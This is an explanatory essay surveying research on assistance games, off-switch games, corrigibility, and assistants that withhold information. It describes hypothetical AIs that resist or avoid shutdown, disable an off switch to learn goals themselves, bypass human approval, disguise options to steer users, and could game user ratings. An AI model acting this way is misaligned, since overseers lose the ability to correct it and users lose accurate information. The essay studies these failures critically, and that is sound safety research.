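In Carey's own example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on the human's goal. There is also a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. A robot with this error always takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down. Learning the human's goal perfectly doesn't help, because the robot rates the risky action higher under both goals. The −50 outcome therefore happens in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is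 worth more than 2, the human would be better off without the robot, whatever she does.

If engineers program the robot to shut down whenever the human orders it to, she can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys. Her average payoff is then 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid situations in which the order would work if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly, while a reward equal to what it would otherwise have earned leaves it indifferent, so any small benefit from avoiding the button will lead it to do so. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems that suggest this difficulty is general. Agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways.

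Milli and colleagues' check wouldn't necessarily help either. Carey imagines a robot that confuses two actions, so that whenever it tries to do the one the human chooses, it does the other. The robot predicts her choices perfectly during the trial period and passes the check, but then it does the wrong thing every time, and never shuts down if that is what she chooses.

Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. This seems right, because people need an off switch most when something else has failed, and in the off-switch game the robot's reason to leave the switch alone comes from the reward function and beliefs that may have failed.

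### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the off-switch game also leaves out any source of information other than the human's decision. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know from them and then decide for itself.

Suppose the human makes mistakes 5% of the time, so that waiting is worth 6 − 9.2 × 0.05 = 5.54. The robot could instead disable the switch and study her past choices until it knows whether the action is good. If this reduces the payoff by 0.2, it is worth 5.8, and the robot prefers it to waiting. The robot is still uncertain and has reason to learn from her, but it no longer needs her to be able to switch it off.

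*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, turns this into a general objection. An AI that is unsure which of several goals is right may let people shut it down, because they know the right goal and will pursue it reasonably well. But it may do better by avoiding shutdown, learning all it can about the goal and then pursuing it more effectively than people would. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. An AI that foresees this may resist shutdown from the start.

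A designer might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people, but that would also remove the AI's reason to defer. The AI has that reason only because it thinks that what people do depends on the right goal, and this dependence makes their behavior evidence about the goal.

The objection matters only if the AI would end up with the wrong goal. Arbital accepts that designers could let an AI learn and act if they could specify starting beliefs that reliably led it to people's true values. The worry is that no one knows how to do this, and uncertainty about goals was supposed to be a safeguard in that case. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research agenda of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

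Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepts that an AI in an assistance game would refuse some shutdowns and sees nothing wrong with that. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents dead, the parents don't serve the toddler by dying. Shah also argues that an AI with a correct model would take great care to learn the goal, because even a very long delay does little harm compared with getting the future wrong. But he agrees that no one knows how to specify such a model, and that assistance games might leave little room for error.

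In the off-switch example, suppose the robot is 99% sure that its action is good, and the human makes mistakes 5% of the time. The robot estimates that acting is worth 9.82 and waiting is worth 9.40, so it bypasses her. If its confidence is justified, she gains 0.42. If the action has only a 60% chance of being good, she gets 2.80 instead of the 5.54 she would get if the robot waited, so she loses 2.74. If these are the only two possibilities, she should want the robot to bypass her only if its confidence is at least 87% likely to be justified. Shah is right about a robot with an accurate model, but a designer who can't tell whether the model is accurate should still want the robot to wait in most cases.

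### Correcting a robot in one move

A human may be unable to correct a robot even if its software has no errors and its list of possible goals includes hers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how this can happen when the robot interprets her actions too literally.

In their example, a human and a robot are building a four-block shape. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and then the robot each add one more. The shape is either low, with both new blocks at the side, or tall, with one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1, so a finished shape is worth 2.

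A literal robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. If she wants the low shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, both positions are equally good, so she puts it at the side half the time. If the robot's initial probability for the low shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side it is

2b / (1 + b)

Suppose b is 0.2 and she wants the low shape. She puts a block at the side, which raises the robot's probability that she wants the low shape to only one third. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, so they build the tall shape either way. This happens whenever b is below one third, even if the robot assumes that she never makes mistakes.

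Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that interprets her move as a message. It reasons in steps:

1. A human who ignores the robot would act as described above.
2. A literal robot would interpret her on that basis, and would occasionally make a mistake.
3. A human who anticipates this would put her block on top if she wanted the tall shape, because the literal robot is then more likely to put its own block at the side. If she wanted the low shape, she would put her block at the side.
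4. The actual robot therefore concludes that a block at the side means the low shape and a block on top means the tall one.

This pragmatic robot learns the human's goal from one move, whatever it believed at the start. The argument depends on the literal robot making occasional mistakes. If it never made any, and b were below one third, both moves would give the human in the third step the same result, and she would have no reason to prefer either.

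Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for games they call action-separable, in which every goal has at least one move that signals it and no other goal, and the human loses no reward by making that move. If both players are perfectly rational, one round of this reasoning leads to an optimal equilibrium, in which they get as much reward as if the robot had known her goal from the start. They also give an algorithm that checks whether a game qualifies and finds the signals. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to each player. They do not cover games where one move is the best signal for several goals, which they leave for future work.

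They tested this by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block-building game, without human participants. As the simulated human became more rational, the literal robot's probability for the low shape levelled off at the limit given by the formula, while the pragmatic robot's approached 100%. With a less rational human, the pragmatic robot can still be wrong. By their formulas, if b is 0.2 and the rationality of the robot in the second step is 1, a block at the side raises the probability to 71% when the human's rationality is 5, but only to 31% when it is 1.

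They call their robot corrigible because the human can get any shape she wants, no matter what the robot believed at first. This claim is narrower than the one Carey was testing, because the game has no off switch and the robot's list of possible goals already includes hers.

The method also relies on her knowing the code. Suppose again that b is 0.2, that this matches how often people want the low shape, and that no one makes careless mistakes. The average reward then depends on whether the human chooses her move as a signal or just builds:

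| | She signals | She just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The pragmatic robot does worse with someone who just builds, because half the people who want the tall shape start at the side and the robot takes this to mean the low one. It does better overall than the literal robot only if more than half of users signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control even if its model of her is inaccurate, because it responds more to what she does. This is an advantage if she uses the robot more than once, since a user who wanted the tall shape and saw the robot misread her can put her block on top next time. With the literal robot, a user who wants the low shape has no better move to try.

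## A Minecraft building assistant: the human partner as a fixed policy

The pragmatic robot's performance in the block-building game depended on how the human chose her moves. A designer training an assistant has to decide in advance how the human will choose, usually by writing down a policy for the human and keeping it fixed. Mathematically, the human then becomes part of the environment. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used this approach to train an assistant for Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The assistant helps people build houses without seeing the plans.

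### From a game to a POMDP

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) gives the example of a doorman. A person walks through a grid of rooms to fetch something, and the assistant can open doors for her. It observes her movements but not her goal. The problem's definition includes her policy, which doesn't have to be a good one.

An assistance game turns into this kind of problem in five steps:

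1. Fix the human's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), which gives the probability that she takes action aᴴ in state s when her goal is θ.
2. Add her goal to the state, which becomes (s, θ). The goal stays the same throughout.
3. Average over her actions, so that the next state depends only on the current one and on the AI's action: T′(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ).
4. Average the reward in the same way: R′(s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).
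5. Let the AI observe s and her past actions, but not θ.

The result has one decision-maker, fixed rules and a partly hidden state, so it is a POMDP. The AI treats the human's actions as evidence about her goal. After each action, it multiplies its probability for each goal by πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose she is equally likely to want the kitchen or the library, and from the hallway she heads east 90% of the time if she wants the kitchen and 30% of the time if she wants the library. When she heads east, the probability that she wants the kitchen rises from 50% to 75%.

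Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the AI's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a POMDP like this. They describe assistance as modelling the human as part of the environment, and so does the notice for a Cambridge talk, *Benefits and Shortcomings of Assistance*.

Much of the assistance game is unchanged. The AI is still unsure of the goal and its reward still depends on θ, so it has the same reasons to learn from the human and not to mislead her.

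A fixed πᴴ leaves out her response to the AI's policy. Suppose she notices that the doorman opens whichever door she approaches, and starts heading east only when she wants the kitchen. One step east now shows that she wants the kitchen, but the doorman still gives it a probability of 75%, because πᴴ hasn't changed.

A designer could add her experience with the doorman to the state, like the counter for unchecked suggestions in the earlier example. But Fern and Tadepalli prove that the problem is already PSPACE-complete even when the goal is the only hidden part and the world is deterministic, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

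They also found an easier case, in which wrong help does no harm and she accepts any help that suits her goal. The assistant can then offer whatever fits the largest share of the goals still possible. Each rejected offer at least halves the remaining probability, so with eight equally likely goals she rejects at most three.

### Cooking with a copy of a human

Researchers first tried training with a fixed human model on tasks where the AI already knew the goal. AI systems had become very strong at games like Go through self-play, in which they train against copies of themselves. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that self-play works less well for cooperation. An AI benefits when a human opponent plays worse than it expects, but its plan may fail when a human partner does. In one of their examples, the AI chooses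 a branch that yields 8 if its partner makes the best move, and gets 1, the worst possible result, when she doesn't.

They tested this on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players. They then put the model into the environment, treating its choices as "part of the dynamics", and trained an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also trained a second imitation model on different games and used it as a partner to test the agent.

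The self-play agents scored highly with copies of themselves but much lower with the test partner. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited there while their partner filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the human model did much better. Its advantage was smaller with 60 real players, but it still beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two.

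Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap was smaller because real players adapt. People worked out which route a self-play agent kept taking and got out of its way, which the test partner couldn't do. The agent trained with the human model couldn't learn to take advantage of people's adaptation, because its training partner never adapted. A fixed model can therefore mislead a designer in testing as well as in training.

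*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that imitation models for this game don't cover everything real players do. Some later projects, such as *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), generate a wide range of training partners instead of using one. This should help when the designer doesn't know who the partner will be, but it doesn't necessarily prepare the agent for a partner whose behavior changes.

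### Houses the assistant has never seen

In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the human sees a blueprint of the house and the assistant has to infer it from what she builds. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. If they were all equally likely, Fern and Tadepalli's halving argument would allow about 1,330 wrong guesses, and a game lasts at most 1,500 steps. But houses have a lot of structure, so an assistant that sees the outline of a foundation can dig out the foundation without knowing anything about the roof.

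Both players get a reward of +1 when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and −1 when either makes a mistake. Placing a block that has probability q of being right therefore has an expected reward of 2q − 1, which is positive only if q is above 50%.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so training mainly taught it to stop placing them, and it never got good enough at guessing the house to earn reward by building. The reward was also noisy because it included the results of the human's actions.

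They got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding an incentive to place correct ones. But they warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the reward and next state for each move, but here both depend on the human's hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The search tries actions for the assistant, samples the human's responses from the network's predictions, and averages the reward over the houses that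 still seem possible. The network also learns to choose the actions the search finds best.

The table shows the results with a simulated human on houses that were not used in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

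After training, the assistant did just as well without the search. A version whose network had no memory of earlier steps didn't help the human, which makes sense if the evidence about the goal lies in the human's earlier actions.

### Eight simulated builders

The assistant can only be as good as the policy that stands in for the human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building 18 houses, half of them with help from an experienced player, and compared eight models of human behavior. Four of these appear below. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicts the actions of real people building alone.

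| Human model | How it chooses | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximises reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | Searches for the most reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | Copies the recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | Searches for reward but stays close to the imitation model | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | – | 80% |

The PPO model approximates a Boltzmann-rational human, a common assumption in research on assistance. It built far too fast and was the worst at predicting real players. Assistants trained with the PPO or AlphaZero model also did worst when tested with all eight models. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors added up and it fell well behind real builders. Laidlaw and colleagues chose piKL for their final assistant.

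This simulated human responds to the assistant, because its imitation model takes the game so far into account. But its way of responding is fixed, and was learned from recordings of people working alone or with a human helper, not with the trained assistant.

Sixteen new participants then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with a model trained to imitate human helpers, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation model 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

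The study is good evidence that a fixed policy can stand in for real people in short sessions. However, each participant built only one house with the assistant, so they had little time to develop new habits. They also worked from a fixed blueprint, so the assistant could not influence what they wanted to build. Changes in habits and preferences could matter much more for a chatbot that someone uses every day, and Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in a similar way, with a language model playing the user.

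### A partner who is still learning what she wants

The Minecraft players knew what they were building, but the human in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) has to find out which options she likes by trying them. In each round she suggests one, and the robot carries out her suggestion or a different option. She then sees how good the result was, while the robot sees only her suggestions.

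If she already knows what she wants and sometimes slips, the robot can choose whatever she has suggested most often. This rule can fail badly if she is still learning. Suppose she has lunch at a familiar café that satisfies her half the time, and a new one would satisfy her 80% of the time. Her first meal at the new café happens to be bad. From then on she suggests the familiar café 95% of the time and the new one 5%, to give it another chance. On her own, she would probably discover after a few more visits that the new café is better. But the robot treats her suggestions of the new café as slips and sends her to the familiar one every time, so she never learns which is better.

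Chan and colleagues prove that a robot following this rule can keep choosing a worse option forever. They also trained robots to help simulated learners over 50 rounds with four options. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the human learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
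| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that ignored the human's learning was worse than no robot. Assuming that she was learning in some way wasn't enough for the human in the first row, who was better off with a robot only if it was trained for exactly her strategy.

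The human in the second row learns badly alone because she abandons even the best option after one failure. But her next suggestion always shows whether the last result was good, so the robot can do the learning for her. Together they did almost as well as the study's best learner did alone.

In another version of the game, the robot chooses in each round whether to act or let her act. A robot with the right model first tries out the options so that she can learn about them, then watches what she picks, and then keeps choosing what seems to be her favourite. It deliberately influences her beliefs, but it has no incentive to mislead her, because its reward depends on what is actually good for her and her preferences can't change.

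Chan and colleagues also solve this version of the problem as a POMDP, but the hidden state now includes everything the human has learned so far. In a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still thought the core idea was good but doubted how useful it was, because human learning is hard to model explicitly. The simulated strategies were also much simpler than real people's.

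### Learning together

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed policy and lets both players learn. In each round, the human sees what she currently wants and acts. The assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. At first they have no shared language, so she has to find actions that are useful in themselves and easy to interpret.

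They measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players got)

The best pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have done best over all the rounds. It is hard to find because even with only ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players and prove that, with α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63), regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the best pair would average 0.8 per round, the algorithms guarantee an average that approaches at least about 0.51. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If the players agree on a code beforehand, regret grows only at about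 T^(1/2). Ignoring constants, this reduces regret per round after 10,000 rounds from 0.1 to 0.01.

The human's algorithm works out a good pair of policies for both players, and she follows her own policy from that pair. She rarely changes policy, so the assistant has time to adapt. The assistant can use any learning method that adapts quickly enough, without a model of her. But the guarantee holds only if she follows her algorithm, and few users would. The designer has replaced the assumption that her policy is fixed with the assumption that she learns in a particular way.

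The assistant also observes the reward, unlike the robot in the original assistance game. If that reward came from a user's ratings in practice, the assistant could gain by influencing those ratings. The human's preferences can change from round to round, but the whole sequence is set before play begins, so the assistant can't affect it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a user like Bob. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn when preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

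### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant could also skip the guessing. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed that it should increase the human's control over her surroundings, which would help with many different goals. Researchers call this control empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures it by how much her current action reveals about later states:

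effective empowerment = E[Σ γᵗ I(aᴴₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

Here s⁺ is a randomly chosen later state, and I is the mutual information between her action and that state. If four doors lead to different rooms that she doesn't leave, and she picks each door equally often, her choice carries 2 bits of information about the later state. If all the doors are locked, it carries none. An assistant that unlocks them raises her empowerment, even with no information about which room she wants.

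The word "effective" means that the measure uses her actual behavior. If she always takes the same door, her choice carries no information, even if other doors are open. An assistant with this objective therefore gets no reward for keeping open an option that she never uses but might need later.

In one Overcooked kitchen, a helper trained this way scored 91 with a simulated human, compared with 39 for one that tried to infer the human's reward and 69 for one that acted at random. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* does not test the method on real people. It also proves a link between empowerment and reward, but only on average over goals spread evenly across all possible states, and only for a Boltzmann-rational human. For a particular person, the two can conflict. For example, a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, so an assistant that maximised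 their options might try to discourage them from having one.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming. Its assistant fills in text that another language model can easily predict and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how an assistant trained to help one person can reduce a bystander's influence, which raises the question of whose control should count.

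An assistant may need a model of the human even if it doesn't guess the human's goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers many goals that people might have and doesn't try to find out which are real. But to work out what people could achieve, the AI must know how they would behave given each goal. This behavior is described by the same policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), that turned the assistance game into a POMDP.

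## When an assistant with the right goal withholds information

In the Minecraft game, both players see every block and only the plan is private. An assistant that searches the web or runs commands for someone sees things she doesn't and affects what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an assistant that shares her goal can have three reasons to hide information from her: to tell her something it knows, to find out what she wants, and to make her choice easier.

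### Telling her less for the same result

In a partially observable assistance game, the human and the AI still share a reward that depends on a goal only she knows, but neither necessarily sees the whole state of the world. The definition adds a set of possible observations for each player and a rule

O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ)

which gives the probability that the human observes oᴴ and the assistant observes oᴬ when the new state is s′ and they have just taken actions aᴴ and aᴬ. The assistant's action appears in this rule, so it can change what she sees without changing anything else.

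An action is observation-interfering if the assistant had another action that would have given the human a more informative signal, with the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward. One signal is more informative than another if someone who sees only the first could produce the second from it, perhaps by adding random noise, but not the other way round. For example, a temperature in degrees is more informative than the word "warm", because anyone can turn the number into the word. An assistant that skips a slow diagnostic test to save time isn't interfering, since running the test would have had a different effect on the state. The definition doesn't depend on what the human already knows, so hiding a fact she saw a minute ago can count as interference.

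The assistant often does best by showing the human more. In one example, it installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human can infer everything it observes from her own observations, then some pair of policies that maximizes expected reward includes no interfering actions.

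### Hiding software versions that won't work

The result changes when the assistant knows something she doesn't. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. If one of the four available versions is compatible, she has a 25% chance of picking it from the full list and a 100% chance if the assistant removes the other three. Removing an entry is an interfering action, because she could have crossed it out herself but can't restore it. Even so, every optimal pair of policies in this game requires the assistant to interfere in this way.

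This is consistent with the theorem that free information never hurts a single decision-maker, which holds because she can always ignore the information. The same argument would extend to two players if the human could always blur her own observation to match what she would have seen under interference. We could then take an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant interferes and replace the interfering action with the more informative one. The human would act exactly as before, so the reward would stay the same. But when she sees the full list of versions, she can't blur it in this way, because she doesn't know which entries the assistant would have removed.

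Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if she could learn more from another policy with the same effects on the state and the reward, given that she knows which policy the assistant is following. Filtering the list isn't interference in this sense, because if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without interference at this level, which extends the theorem about single decision-makers to two players with a shared goal.

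The result shows only that the assistant's policy as a whole needn't leave the human less informed than it could make her. The assistant may still interfere with individual observations. At the policy level, some inaction also counts as interference. If an assistant knows a door is locked and could show her this by trying the handle, it interferes by not trying.

If the assistant can send her messages conveying everything it observes, some optimal pair has no interfering actions either, because the assistant can tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

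### Disguising a choice to learn what she wants

In another example, the human picks one of two computers in a cluster for a job, and the assistant later picks one for her next job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether the processor is made by AMD or Intel. The assistant doesn't know either preference.

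Suppose both computers on offer have ordinary processors, one from each maker. The right maker is worth 1 to her now, and the right type of computer will be worth 10 later. If she just takes her favourite, the assistant learns which maker she prefers, but has to guess the type. It can instead make one of the two look like a GPU machine. Her choice then shows which type she wants, although she gets her preferred maker only half the time. If every combination of preferences is equally likely, the average rewards are:

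| | First job | Next job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the true list and takes her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one computer | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She sees the true list and chooses by an agreed code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She sees the true list and tells the assistant what she wants | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the third row, she might pick the first computer if she prefers GPUs and the second if she doesn't. So if she plays optimally, the assistant doesn't need the disguise. But few people would think of such a code. Emmons and colleagues also prove that in some games of this kind, every optimal pair of policies requires either interference or a human who gives up immediate reward in order to communicate. Letting the assistant send messages to her doesn't change this, because she is the one who has the missing information.

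A channel from her to the assistant does remove the incentive. Channels in both directions also remove the reason to filter the software list. Some optimal pair of policies then has no interference of either kind and lets her take everything she sees at face value. The obvious use of such a channel is for the assistant to ask her questions. Emmons and colleagues reply that the assistant may have many decisions to make, and asking about each would be tiresome. That may justify asking rarely, but it seems a weak reason to fake a computer's specifications.

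### Making a choice easier

If the human makes mistakes, the assistant can also have a reason to interfere when neither player has private information. Suppose the human must choose between two options for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that only identifies the better option.

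She is Boltzmann-rational, so she chooses the better option with probability

e^(βd) / (e^(βd) + 1)

where d is the difference in expected value and β is her degree of rationality. With β = 1, the results are:

| What she reads | Difference she sees | Chance of choosing correctly | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 7 or 1 | 99.9% or 73.1% | 3.862 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.928 |

The manual makes her careless when it reveals that little is at stake. The summary hides this, so she is careful every time.

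Emmons and colleagues introduce the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their formula doesn't include length. The summary's advantage comes entirely from how the Boltzmann model links errors to stakes, and it reverses at β = 0.1, where the manual is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39. An assistant that overestimates how rational she is could therefore withhold details that would have helped her.

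Too much information can also mislead someone who makes no random errors. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that shares a person's goal and chooses which facts about a case to show her. Using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, Guo and Spiess simulated a reader who takes the chosen facts at face value. Showing ten facts chosen for each home led to better decisions than showing all 43. They also prove that a policy designed for readers who draw conclusions from what is missing can do arbitrarily badly with readers who don't. This is a serious problem for an assistant that communicates by leaving things out, because it may not know which kind of reader it has.

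### Choosing among five products

Hiding things can also destroy information that only the human has. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated shopping game. Each of five products has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees only the first attribute, and the assistant sees the second for some of the products. The assistant hides between zero and four products, starting with those it expects to be worst, and the human chooses among the rest using only the attribute she sees. The researchers ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average payoff in each setting.

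When the human chose almost at random (β = 0.01) and the assistant could privately see two product attributes, the assistant got the highest payoff by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. The loss from hiding products grew as she became more rational. The assistant gained more from hiding products when it had more private information. When it had none, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff.

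The rules of the game are simple enough to calculate the extreme cases exactly:

| Products hidden | She chooses perfectly, assistant sees nothing | She chooses perfectly, assistant sees all five | She chooses at random, assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

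If the assistant could tell a perfect chooser everything it saw, the two would average 1.48, which is better than any amount of hiding achieves. The simulated human draws no conclusions from a product's absence, and no real people took part.

### An off switch when each player knows something

A robot in the ordinary off-switch game always has reason to wait for a human who makes no mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an AI can lack this reason when it also has private information. In their example, an AI has code that deletes files and works on only one version of the human's operating system. The human knows which version she has, and the AI knows which version the code is for. The four combinations of installed version and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

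| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks first, the human refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Their average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal pair of policies, so the AI acts without asking a perfectly rational human half the time. If the AI could tell her which code it had, it could always ask, and they would average 2.

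More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies has the AI always wait if its observations add nothing to hers, and that it never has to wait if hers add nothing to its own. Giving her more information can make the AI wait less. In a version with three operating systems, telling her exactly which one she has raises the best payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the AI goes from always waiting to waiting with only one of its two types of code. Part of the reason is that waiting gives her information. If the AI waits with only one type, she knows which type it has when it waits. Adding one message to those the AI can send can even take it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

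In these games, giving either player more information never lowers the best achievable payoff. But if the human ignores what she could infer from the AI's decision to ask her, telling her more can lower the payoff they get, so the AI has a reason to withhold information.

Bypassing the human maximises her payoff in the model, but Garber and colleagues argue that it may still harm her, because that payoff may not capture everything she wants. She might, for instance, care about being asked.

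Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives a case in which a robot's failure to ask is plainly bad for its operator. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of damage. On average the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is damaged. But if she doesn't treat a request for approval as a warning, asking lowers the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead and the load falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when something is wrong, it asks and she stops it. She could learn this over time from a robot that asks only about real hazards, even though its first requests achieve nothing.

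A designer can also make waiting a priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deferring to the human first, followed by keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, avoiding side effects and finally the task. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, the AI always waits, whatever each player knows. In the file-deletion game without messages, this would reduce the average payoff from 1.75 to 1, which may be acceptable in return for a reliable off switch. But it doesn't guarantee that the human is well informed, because Nayebi's truthfulness score penalises only false statements, and an AI that says nothing still gets the maximum score.

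### Interference, manipulation and deception

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because interference need not give the human false beliefs. If the assistant's policy is fixed and the human knows the policy and the rules of the game, she can work out the correct probability of every state from what she has observed. If the policy changes between games, she also needs to know how it changes. She can be uncertain about the policy as long as her beliefs about it are well calibrated.

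Suppose a software version is available 80% of the time and, independently, compatible half the time. A user who knows that the assistant hides incompatible versions can work out that a version missing from its list has a two-thirds chance of being available. Many users would instead take the list at face value and conclude that the version is unavailable.

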